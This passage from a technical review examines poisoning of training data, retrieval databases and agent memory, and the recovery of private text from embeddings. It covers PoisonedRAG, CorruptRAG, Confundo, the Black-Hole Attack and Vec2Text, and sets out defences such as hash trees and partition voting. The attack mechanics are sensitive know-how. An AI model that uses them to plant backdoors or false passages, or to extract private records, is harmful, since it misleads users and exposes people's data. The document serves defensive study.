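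Falling scores on ordinary tests are a poor warning sign of poisoning, because fine-tuning on clean data can lower them even more. Llama answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly before fine-tuning, 75 after fine-tuning on a poisoned file, and only 50 after fine-tuning on a file without poison. Souly's team attributes part of the drop to the fine-tuning data, which had no multiple-choice questions, so the models had trouble answering with just a letter.

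Many fine-tuning and classification datasets also contain labels, and an attacker may be able to change these without touching the text, image or sound. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tried this on a small model that identifies vehicles from street recordings in Melbourne. The dataset has about 9,600 clips, 84% of them cars and fewer than 3% trucks. Dahme changed the label of 48 truck recordings to "car". Over three runs, the retrained model classified an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

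The 48 relabelled recordings make up only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the roughly 182 truck recordings in the training set. A model that simply chose the most common label for truck sounds would still classify most trucks correctly, since three-quarters of the labels were correct. The trained model probably failed on trucks because they can sound like cars and it had thousands of car recordings to learn from. Dahme suggests that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the model to learn what a truck sounds like. Deleting the 48 recordings instead of relabelling them would show how much of the damage came from the false labels and how much from the shortage of correct ones.

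Dahme uses a bound to explain why overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack. If a class makes up a share β of the test set and the attack affects only that class, overall accuracy can fall by at most β, even if the model gets every member of the class wrong. For trucks, that is about 2.7 percentage points. An insurer whose model sorts claims into common types and a few rare ones has the same problem and can address it by checking accuracy for each type separately.

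The bound is sound, but some of the experiment's figures are hard to reconcile. If the clean model had recognised all the trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet the reported accuracy did not change. The clean model may have already confused many trucks with vehicles other than cars, or the poisoned model may have done better on the other classes. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks in another run, although the training set contained only 182. The result is good evidence that changing a few labels can ruin a small model's accuracy on a rare class, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

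### How far this is from frontier training

The largest model that Souly's team pretrained had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text. NIST's example, with 520 billion weights and 11 trillion tokens, is about 40 times larger in both respects. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up about four tokens in every 100 million. The number of documents needed did not grow over the twentyfold range the team tested, so the possibility should be taken seriously, but applying that result to a model 40 times larger is an extrapolation.

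The researchers also placed their documents directly in the training data, bypassing crawlers, filters and rewriting. The random characters used in the nonsense experiments would rarely survive rewriting. Prose like that used by Hu and colleagues would probably survive more often, but they did not test this.

Commercial developers also train in more stages. Many now add a phase between pretraining and post-training with a larger proportion of high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on planted behaviour is unknown. Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not show a pretraining backdoor surviving realistic post-training. Hu's team has come closest to showing this, but used models that are small by commercial standards and a command that never varies. It is still unknown whether planted text could teach an agent to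 do something that requires judgement, such as adding a subtle flaw to whatever program it is writing.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers of the largest models plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs, using several different amounts of manipulated data, and publish how many remain in the finished model. The developers would know the triggers in advance and could measure the effect at full scale, which outside researchers cannot afford to do.

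## Experiments: manipulated records in databases that models search

In tests of retrieval poisoning on public question sets, planting one to five passages per question usually made the model give the attacker's answer, even when the database held millions of genuine passages. The main doubt is whether the results would hold for a company's own database.

### How a planted passage changes an answer

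The attack works only if the search software retrieves the planted passage and the model then relies on it more than on the other passages in its prompt.

Suppose the insurer's customers have thirty days to report storm damage. A claimant who missed the deadline sends a letter that repeats the question of how long customers have and answers "ninety days". The indexing software copies the letter into the vector database. When someone asks the assistant about the deadline, the software gives the model the two closest passages.

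| Passage | Similarity to the question | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted letter: ninety days | 0.93 | Yes |
| Claims handbook: thirty days | 0.82 | Yes |
| Policy wording: thirty days | 0.80 | No |

The letter scores highest because it contains the question, while the handbook and the policy only state the rule. It also replaces the policy wording in the prompt, so the model receives one passage for each answer instead of two that agree.

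Software that retrieves k passages will include the planted one unless at least k others score higher. A million more passages about dental claims might score around 0.3, so they would not displace it. More passages about the storm deadline can help only if the software retrieves enough of them. If the insurer added three that scored 0.85 and the software still retrieved two, the prompt would contain the letter and one genuine passage, as before. If it retrieved five, the prompt would contain the letter and four genuine passages, and so more support for the answer "thirty days".

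### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out these two conditions and ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used three public question sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, whose databases hold 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. For each of 100 questions per set, they chose a wrong answer and had GPT-4 write five short texts supporting it. They put the question at the front of each text and added the texts to the database. The software retrieved five passages per question. Across eight language models, the attack success rate was between 88% and 99%.

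The attacker in this version knew the exact wording of each question but could not read the database, or query or inspect the embedding model or the language model. In a second version, the attacker also had a copy of the embedding model, which made little difference in most cases.

Two simpler attacks show why both conditions matter. When Zou and colleagues planted only the question, the software retrieved it every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of the questions from the Natural Questions dataset. When they planted the false texts without the question, the software retrieved about half of them, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 69% of the questions.

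They also measured how success depended on the number of planted passages among the five in the prompt.

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Models based their answer on a single false passage among five about half the time, although random choice would have selected it only a fifth of the time. One reason is that the other four passages often don't answer the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five.

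As the worked example suggests, the size of the database mattered little. With 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the success rate was still 94% to 100%. Retrieving more passages weakened the attack. When the software retrieved 50 passages, about five of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%.

In 2026 another team repeated the attack on eight models newer than those in the original experiment, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, and it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

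### From five planted texts to one

Five near-identical texts about one question might attract attention, so Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to one text per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses a text that describes the correct answer as out of date and the attacker's answer as its replacement. The attacker must know the correct answer, but could get it by asking the assistant. When the assistant retrieved five passages, CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across four OpenAI models, compared with 52% to 83% for PoisonedRAG with one text.

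CorruptRAG also holds up better when the model is given more correct information. In that test, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. Extra genuine passages therefore help much less if the planted one gives the model a reason to disregard them. The insurer can't simply have its model ignore every notice of a new rule, because its rules do change and customers would then be given old ones.

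Both experiments made the attack easier by storing each planted text whole. Real systems first split documents into passages, and a split in the middle of a planted text can separate the part that matches the search from the part that contains the false answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that earlier attacks became much less effective under these conditions.

They then trained a small model to write planted texts that would still work after being split. During training, they split each text at a random point and rewarded the model according to how well the better half worked. They also rewarded texts that still worked when the question was worded differently. The attacker only needs to get a document into the target system. On questions about Harry Potter, with passages of 128 tokens and three retrieved per question, a single planted text averaging about 31 words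 succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack.

Rewording the questions lowered Confundo's success rate by only 7%, while the success rates of earlier attacks fell by 40% to 50%. Zou's team had found a smaller drop than 40% for PoisonedRAG, whose success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The difference may be due to the number of planted texts, because when there are five, one can match a rewording that another misses.

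Besides changing facts, planted text can slant a model's answers or block them. Confundo raised the share of negative answers to controversial questions from 6% to 60% on one model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists other attacks whose passages make an assistant refuse to answer. If this happened to an insurer's assistant, customers might never learn that they have a valid claim.

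### Questions the attacker cannot predict

All these attacks require the attacker to guess roughly what users will ask. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, but its attacker must control software between the user and the database, such as a plugin or a proxy server. The attacker plants five passages about one chosen question in the database and uses the software to add that question to every query, along with an instruction to answer it. The search then finds the planted passages whatever the user asked.

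The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on Natural Questions and 89% to 99% on MS MARCO. An attack counted as successful if the reply to a user's question contained a false answer to a different question, chosen by the attacker. A customer who asks about roof tiles and gets a false claim about who directed a film will probably notice that something is wrong. The researchers also used only one target question per question set, so an unusually easy or hard target could have affected the results.

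For comparison, they planted passages from an older attack that does not alter the query, and these succeeded 0% of the time on Natural Questions. This is weak evidence that planted passages alone can't affect unknown questions, because the search rarely retrieved these particular passages.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Black-Hole Attack, which works through the database alone and gets planted vectors (embeddings) returned for many questions the attacker doesn't know in advance. The attacker needs permission to write raw vectors directly into the database, and places them near the centre of the stored vectors, where there is normally almost nothing.

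The centre is a good position because a vector there is closer to a typical stored vector than another typical stored vector is. Suppose the stored vectors scatter independently around their centre, at an average squared distance of m. The average squared distance between two of them is then 2m, because both vectors' scatter contributes. The typical distance to the centre is therefore shorter by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

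In two dimensions, a vector planted at the centre of a large collection would rarely be the closest match, because distances vary so much that most vectors have some neighbour closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all distances are close to the average, so even a vector's nearest neighbour may be further away than the centre. Li and colleagues prove this for vectors that follow a normal distribution, provided the number of dimensions with substantial variation is large compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Real embeddings form clusters by topic, so the researchers divided them into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each.

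When planted vectors made up 1% of the database, at least one appeared in the top ten results for 94.4% of HotpotQA questions and, with the same embedding model, 46.2% of MS MARCO questions. Both figures measure retrieval, not changed answers. In a test of a complete RAG system on HotpotQA, the F1 score, which measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one, fell from 51.8 to 37.0. The answers got worse, but F1 does not measure how often the model repeated what the attacker had planted.

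The attack also needs far more records than PoisonedRAG. One per cent of HotpotQA's database is about 52,000 vectors, and one per cent of the insurer's is 2,000. A claimant could not insert them by sending letters, because the indexing software, not the claimant, computes each letter's embedding. A stranger could insert them directly into a database that allows anonymous writing, as many of the open databases in UpGuard's scan probably did.

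Attackers can also publish a dataset with precomputed embeddings and wait for someone to load it. In tests on copies of three such datasets, planted vectors took 71% to 76% of the top ten search results. Attackers who know which embedding model a database uses don't need to read the database itself. Li's team computed cluster centres from public questions instead, and the planted vectors took more than 30% of the top ten results in 10 of 14 collections. In several collections this worked better than using the target's own embeddings, probably because users' questions resemble other questions more than they resemble documents.

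| Attack | Access needed | Planted records | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Submitting documents | 5 per question | The reply contains the attacker's answer |
| CorruptRAG | Submitting a document | 1 per question | The reply contains the attacker's answer |
| Confundo | Submitting a document | 1 per question | The reply contains the attacker's answer |
| PIDP-Attack | Submitting documents and altering users' queries | 5 in total | The reply contains a false answer to a different question |
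| Black-Hole Attack | Writing raw vectors | 1% of the database | A planted vector is among the top ten results |

### The saved memory of agents

An agent's saved memory is often a searched database too. The agent's software stores notes after a task, for example that a customer prefers email, and when a new task begins, it retrieves the notes most similar to it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* therefore treats planted memories as a kind of retrieval poisoning that can persist across sessions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 publications, also lists memory poisoning as a threat to agents.

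Because the agent writes the notes itself, an attacker may only need to put text where the agent will read it, such as in a conversation, an email or a web page. If the insurer's assistant made notes on incoming letters, "ninety days" might remain in its memory after staff had deleted the letter, with no record that the figure came from a claimant. A planted note could affect any customer if all customers share the memory, but it would mostly mislead the customer who planted it if only their own sessions use it.

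In the experiment closest to memory poisoning, Zou's team gave an agent a poisoned document database to search. The attack succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% in the basic system. The agent writes its own search terms, which probably match the planted question less closely than the user's words do. Someone who plants a false note in an agent's memory would face the same problem, since the note has no effect until a later task resembles it. But the researchers put the documents directly into the database and did not test whether an agent would save a false note, so their percentages are not estimates of how often memory poisoning works.

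### Comparison with poisoned training data

Retrieval poisoning and data poisoning differ considerably, but both depend more on what the clean data contains about the attacker's subject than on how much clean data there is.

A planted passage can take effect without a training run, so an attacker can test and revise it quickly. For example, a claimant who can question the assistant can see whether a letter worked and send a better one the next day, while someone who poisons a training set may get one attempt per run.

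Planted passages usually affect few questions beyond those the attacker targeted. When Zou's team asked 1,000 other questions, the software retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. The Black-Hole Attack affects many more questions, but only in systems that search the altered database. Poisoned pretraining data, by contrast, could affect every organisation that uses the resulting model.

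Staff can delete a planted passage once they find it. Planted vectors are harder to spot because the text attached to them may look harmless. Li and colleagues point out that recomputing all the embeddings with a new model removes planted vectors, but they consider this too expensive to do often in large production systems. It would be a small job for the insurer's 200,000 passages.

Retrieval poisoning is also easier to trace than training data poisoning. The assistant's software can record which passages it retrieved for each answer, so an investigator can start from a wrong answer, find the passage that caused it and look up who supplied the document. No such record links a trained model's answer to a line in its training file. Tracing works only if the insurer keeps these logs and somebody notices that the answer was wrong.

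### How closely the tests match a company's database

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, PIDP-Attack and the more recent *InceptionRAG* (2026) all use the same three question sets. The questions often have a short factual answer, such as a songwriter's name, and the researchers usually gave the attacker their exact wording. A company's documents could be harder or easier to poison. The insurer's storm deadline may appear in the handbook, several policies and hundreds of letters, so a planted passage would have to compete with many others. A rule about a rare type of claim may appear only once, which would make the attack easier than in most of the tests.

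Like Confundo, *DisarmRAG* (2025) says that earlier attacks do badly in realistic settings. Both papers introduce their own attacks, which is a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of older ones. Still, Confundo's success rate suggests that an attacker can plan for documents being cut into passages and questions being reworded.

Search software can also differ from the software in the tests. Large databases commonly use approximate search, which saves time by not comparing the question with every record. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) questions whether results from exact search apply to these databases. They seem to apply for planted vectors, since Li's team tried three approximate methods and found about the same success as with exact search. This does not show whether they also apply for planted text.

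Many systems also have a reranker, a second model that compares the retrieved passages with the question more carefully. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that adding one greatly reduced the success of existing attacks. Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time with a reranker. Hu and colleagues say this is because the order of the passages had little effect on the answer, which suggests that their reranker changed the order without discarding any passages. A reranker that chose the best three passages out of fifty could have a larger effect.

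Most of the success rates come from a program that checks whether the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. In one of Zou's examples, the program counted a success when the model wrote that the attacker's composer had written a musical "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When people checked the Natural Questions results for GPT-4, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%, so the error was small in that experiment. Such errors can matter more in comparisons of defences. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that the ranking of defences can change with the criteria for success, such as whether a reply has to endorse the false answer or only mention it.

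None of these experiments used a company's private documents. The insurer could get a more relevant figure by planting harmless false passages in an isolated copy of its own database and testing it with real customer questions. It would need to keep its usual passage length, number of retrieved passages and language model, because each of these affected the results in at least one study.

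## Experiments: recovering private text from vector databases

Experiments since 2023 have shown that text can be recovered from embeddings, which some organisations store or share instead of text because they believe that a list of numbers reveals nothing to a thief. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) notes that this belief is common. Researchers have reconstructed sentences of about two dozen words exactly, and have recovered patients' names from the embeddings of short medical notes. Longer passages are much harder to reconstruct word for word.

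### When the text leaks with the embeddings

A thief who copies a whole vector database can usually just read the source text, because the database stores it alongside the embeddings, as Wanger found. Search software needs this text because it finds the closest embeddings and then fetches the matching records from storage, as Li and colleagues describe.

Embedding inversion, the reconstruction of text from its embedding, matters when embeddings leak without the text. Some companies keep their documents on their own computers and send only the embeddings to an outside search service, which returns the number of the matching document. If the insurer used such a service, a thief who broke into it would get 200,000 embeddings and no letters. Elaasar and Lopes add that programs also pass embeddings to each other and hold them in memory, and that some organisations may keep only embeddings to comply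 with data minimisation rules.

### Guessing and correcting

An embedding model φ turns a text x into an embedding e = φ(x). A thief who has e wants the text whose embedding is most similar to it, the x that maximises cos(φ(x), e). The thief can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^143 possible texts of 32 tokens.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and a second to correct the guess. Their method, Vec2Text, embeds the guess with the same model that produced the stolen embedding. The second model receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess. The process repeats up to 50 times in the main tests.

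In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birthplace and year of birth, and its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess corrected the year and added that Gass was a painter. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched exactly, with a similarity of 1.00. The attacker can therefore usually tell when a guess is correct without seeing the original.

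Training requires millions of texts paired with their embeddings. An attacker who can use the embedding model can make these pairs from public text instead of stealing them. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens each cost $35.

### How recovery falls with length

Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on GTR-base, an openly available embedding model, and on OpenAI's ada-002. The texts resembled those used in training. Token F1 measures how well the tokens in the reconstruction match those in the original, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

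| Embedding model | Length of text | Recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
| ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |

The method therefore recovered most of the words in an 81-token passage, but rarely the whole passage perfectly. Token F1 was only 51.5 on news articles, which differed from the training texts and were cut to 128 tokens. The score probably fell partly because an embedding contains the same quantity of numbers however long the text is. The researchers did not test passages longer than 128 tokens, though many companies cut their documents into longer ones.

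Seputis and Langerak (2025) reproduced the main result in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. Using the published inversion models, they recovered 94.0% of the 32-token texts from GTR-base and 8.1% of the 81-token texts from ada-002. They also found that an inversion model works badly on text lengths it was not trained for. The published model for ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts. The 60.9% in the table came from a separate model that Morris's team had not released. An attacker facing passages of many lengths might have to train several models.

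Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text on newer commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one short sentence. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 18.5% and 31.6% from Mistral's model. The health-related texts were chatbot prompts written by people, often with stock openings that are easy to guess, so these rates may not apply to medical records. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and followed only one guess at a time. With the same settings, they recovered 6% to 15% of texts from GTR-base, far below Morris's 92%, so a more thorough search would probably recover more from the commercial models too.

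### Names, diagnoses and passwords

A reconstructed medical note with one wrong word still exposes the patient, so counting only exact matches understates the leak. Morris and colleagues tested 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the removed patient names with invented ones. Their attack recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names. It recovered specialised terms such as "hypoxic" less reliably than common clinical words. One reconstruction slightly misspelt the surname but still showed that an infant was on a breathing tube.

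Every extract in that test contained a name, and none was longer than two or three lines. The insurer's passages might contain one name among several hundred words, and these experiments do not show how often an attacker would recover it.

Passwords are harder to recover because they have little meaning for an embedding to capture. Seputis and Langerak embedded 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak and recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, but none from GTR-base embeddings. They embedded each password by itself, but a password in a vector database would normally be inside a longer passage.

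### Attacks with less access to the embedding model

Vec2Text queries the original embedding model after every guess, so the attacker has to know which model it is and be able to use it. The length of the embeddings helps narrow down the model, since text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers and Mistral's model produces 1,024. But length alone doesn't always identify the model, because many models produce 768.

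Raelijohn and colleagues developed a way to identify the model by querying the search system. The attacker sends unusual queries, such as strings of random letters, and runs the same queries through each candidate model on a copy of the documents. If A and B are the sets of documents returned by the real system and by a candidate, the attacker computes |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 when the sets are identical, and rules out any candidate that scores lower. Since this requires a copy of the collection, it would not work directly on the insurer's private letters. The researchers were more concerned about systems that search public documents, where users' queries are the secret.

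Several newer attacks need less data or fewer queries. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few text-embedding pairs and reports that earlier methods trained on between 100,000 and 5 million. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) uses a small leaked set of pairs and never queries the original model. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also makes no queries during the attack, but it first trains on 2 million text samples for most of the embedding models it covers. It reports accuracies of 75% to 81%, probably measured on individual tokens rather than whole texts.

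*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the training step. A language model generates the text one token at a time, and a small embedding model on the attacker's computer scores the candidates. The attacker sends a few candidates to the original embedding model and uses the embeddings it returns to improve a formula that converts local embeddings into the original model's format. With text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 38 out of 100 for word overlap on 200 general texts and 36 on 200 medical texts. It therefore loses little accuracy on specialised subjects, but it recovers fragments rather than whole sentences.

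Kim and colleagues report that Vec2Text scored only about 10 on the same texts, but they trained it on just 1,000 pairs. An attacker who can query the original model can cheaply generate millions of pairs, so Zero2Text's advantage is greatest when the provider strictly limits queries or the attacker wants only a few texts.

### Translating between embedding models

Raelijohn and colleagues concluded that all the inversion attacks they compared need either the original embedding model or leaked pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, vec2vec, that needs neither. It builds on the observation that different models give the same text completely different numbers, but the same texts tend to be close together in each model's embeddings. The attacker embeds other texts with a familiar model and trains a translator to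 turn the stolen embeddings into that model's format. Training rewards translations that look like the familiar model's own embeddings, return to the original when translated back, and keep the distances between texts.

The researchers translated embeddings of hospital records to see what a thief could learn from them. For each record, they picked the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one applied to the patient.

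| Embeddings compared with the disease descriptions | Success, models built on different language models |
|---|---|
| Without translation | 3–20% |
| Translated by vec2vec | 9–36% |
| With the correct model for both | 76–100% |

Translation usually helped for these pairs, but it recovered only a fraction of what someone with the correct model could learn. When both embedding models were built on the same underlying language model, the thief could compare the embeddings directly and succeed 40% to 98% of the time. Translation lowered that rate for every such pair.

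Jha's team also reconstructed text from the translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original. Revealing only that an email concerned an expense report was enough to count, so the figure measures leaked subject matter and cannot be compared with the exact-match rates for Vec2Text.

The method needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, a translator trained on 50,000 embeddings found the correct match among 8,192 candidates 81% of the time, but one trained on 10,000 did so only 1% of the time. The insurer's 200,000 would be plenty by this measure. However, Jha's team used Wikipedia text for both models, whereas a thief would match insurance letters with whatever text seemed similar, which could work less well.

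### Noise and rounding

An operator can make inversion harder by adding random noise to every stored embedding. Morris and colleagues drew the noise for each of an embedding's 768 numbers independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation λ. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results rank near the top of the first ten. They measured reconstruction with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when more word sequences match the original text.

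| Noise λ | Similarity to the original embedding | Search quality | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

For an embedding of length 1 with d numbers, the similarity in the second column is approximately 1/√(1 + λ²d). At λ = 0.01, the noise moves each embedding slightly, which spoils the wording of the recovered text but lowers search quality by only about 2%. At λ = 0.1, the noise is nearly three times as long as the embedding, and search stops working. An operator therefore has to choose λ carefully, and the right value depends on d.

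Rounding each number to 8 bits is simpler and also saves storage. Seputis and Langerak found that it cut the BLEU score from 59.1 to 19.0 on one dataset, from 35.9 to 27.3 on another, and by varying amounts on three more. Search quality fell by at most about 2%.

The tests of both defences used inversion models trained on clean, unrounded embeddings. They do not show how well an attack would work if the attacker knew about the defence and trained on noisy or rounded embeddings. Kim and colleagues conclude that noise does not adequately stop Zero2Text, even when the operator calibrates the noise to meet differential privacy, a formal limit on how much an output can reveal about its input.

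If embeddings still work for search after noise is added, a thief can search them too. Someone with the stolen embeddings and the right embedding model could embed the phrase "cancer treatment" and find the closest entries, as the insurer's own software would. Morris and colleagues similarly note that someone may still be able to infer a patient's area of treatment when the reconstruction score is low. Encrypted search also aims to prevent this, but by a different method than adding noise.

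### Leaks through the assistant

Protecting the embeddings does not prevent data extraction attacks, in which someone, such as a customer, asks the assistant questions designed to make it repeat the passages it has retrieved.

If the software retrieves five passages per question, copying the insurer's whole collection of 200,000 passages would take at least 40,000 questions. Retrieval also returns some passages repeatedly. If each question retrieved five at random, the share still unseen after q questions would be about e^(−5q/200,000), so collecting 95% would take around 120,000 questions, or two weeks at one every ten seconds. A real search would favour some passages and might never return others. But an attacker who wants one claimant's medical report may need only one question containing the claimant's name.

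A membership inference attack tests whether a particular document is in the collection. This can be damaging even if the attacker already has the document, since finding someone's medical report in a claims database reveals that they made a claim. The attacker might ask the assistant about a detail that appears only in that report and check whether the answer is correct.

One correct answer may be weak evidence that the report is in the database. Suppose the attacker puts the chance that it is there at 1%, and the assistant gives the correct detail 90% of the time when the report is present and guesses it 2% of the time when the report is absent. After one correct answer, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 31%. A second correct answer about an unrelated detail raises it to about 95%. A published success rate for such a test therefore means little without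 the false alarm rate and a realistic starting probability.

Bodea and colleagues include both attacks in their classification of RAG privacy risks. They distinguish five kinds of leakage, four involving data that passes through the system and one involving users' prompts. They describe where each leak could arise and which protections researchers have proposed, but they did not rerun the attacks, so the classification is not evidence that any of them would succeed against a particular company. Their search ended in July 2025 and left out preprints less than a year old, so it does not cover most of the inversion work described above.

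The experimental evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. Two teams measured how well short texts can be recovered from embeddings, and their results closely match. Raelijohn and colleagues showed on a working RAG system that specially designed queries can reveal which embedding model it uses. It is reasonable to infer from how RAG works that someone could extract most of a company's private collection through its assistant, but none of these experiments measured this. Protections are even less developed, since Bodea and colleagues found that many of those in the literature are still immature proposals.

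## Theory: what can be proved about integrity, poisoning and secrecy

Mathematical guarantees exist for detecting altered records, limiting the effect of planted records, proving which data a developer trained on, and searching data without decrypting it. Detecting altered records takes little computation and works for any kind of data. The other guarantees become much harder to use as models grow, and none of them establishes whether a record is true.

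### Hash trees

If the insurer keeps one hash of its whole fine-tuning file, a changed hash shows that the file changed but not which record. Checking a single record also requires hashing all 50,000. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids both problems.

Suppose a dataset has eight training records, each with a text and a label. The owner hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

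| Level | Hashes | Changes if record 3 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Records | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 | h3 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 | h34 |
| Fours | h1234, h5678 | h1234 |
| Root | R | R |

If someone changes the label of record 3 from "storm" to "wear and tear", h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and R. An owner who kept the old tree can find the altered record by comparing the two trees from the top down and following the branch that differs.

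The tree also lets a person who holds only R check that record 3 belongs to the set. They need the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. They compute h3 from the record, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine that with h12 to get h1234, and combine that with h5678. If the result equals R, the record was in the set. For N records this takes about log₂ N hashes, which is 16 for the insurer's 50,000 examples and 18 for its 200,000 passages. At 32 bytes each, 16 hashes take 512 bytes.

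All this assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

Dahme, who relabelled the truck recordings, proposes a hash tree as a defence. Each record's hash covers its identifier, its label, the audio file and the file's processed version. The owner signs the root of the tree. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if it differs from the signed one. Publishing the root in an append-only log would also keep the owner from quietly replacing it later.

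A valid signature on a matching root proves that the records have not changed since somebody with the signing key signed them. It does not prove that they were true or harmless at that time. If the insurer's contractor writes 100 backdoor examples in March and the data team signs the root in April, every later check will pass, because the file still contains what the team signed. Dahme's scheme would likewise catch the 48 false truck labels only if the attacker changed them after signing.

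The signature on last year's root is still valid, so an attacker who can replace both the file and its root with last year's versions could bring back claims rules that the insurer has withdrawn. To prevent this, the training program also has to check a date or version number. Even then, the root covers only one file and cannot show whether the model provider also trained on other data.

### Voting among separately trained models

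Other guarantees allow for bad records and limit their effect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed one for classifiers, models that choose a label from a fixed list. A hash function assigns each record to one of k parts using only the record's contents, so adding a record never moves the others. The developer trains a separate model on each part. To classify a new case, all k models vote and the label with the most votes wins, with a fixed rule for ties.

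An inserted record goes into only one part, so it can influence only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the winning margin by two votes. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, r insertions cannot change the answer as long as a − b > 2r.

Suppose the insurer sorts claims by type with 1,000 models, each trained on 50 of its 50,000 labelled claims. For one claim, 780 models vote for "storm", 200 for "wear and tear" and 20 for other types. The margin is 580, so up to 289 insertions cannot change the answer. To tolerate 250 insertions, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in Souly's pretraining experiments, the insurer needs a margin above 500, and therefore at least 501 models even if they all agree. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version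 may land in another. Tolerating 250 alterations would therefore require a margin above 1,000, which is impossible with 1,000 models.

The proof assumes that the same records always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the records in each part and fixed the random numbers used in training. The proof guarantees the same answer that clean data would have given, but that answer may be wrong.

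Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger margin but gives each model less training data. Levine and Feizi tested this on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
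| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None; the vote was wrong on most images |

With the data split into 3,000 parts, each model was trained on about 20 images of digits and was wrong half the time, but the vote was usually right. Photographs are harder to learn, and finer splits of them lowered both the tolerance and the accuracy.

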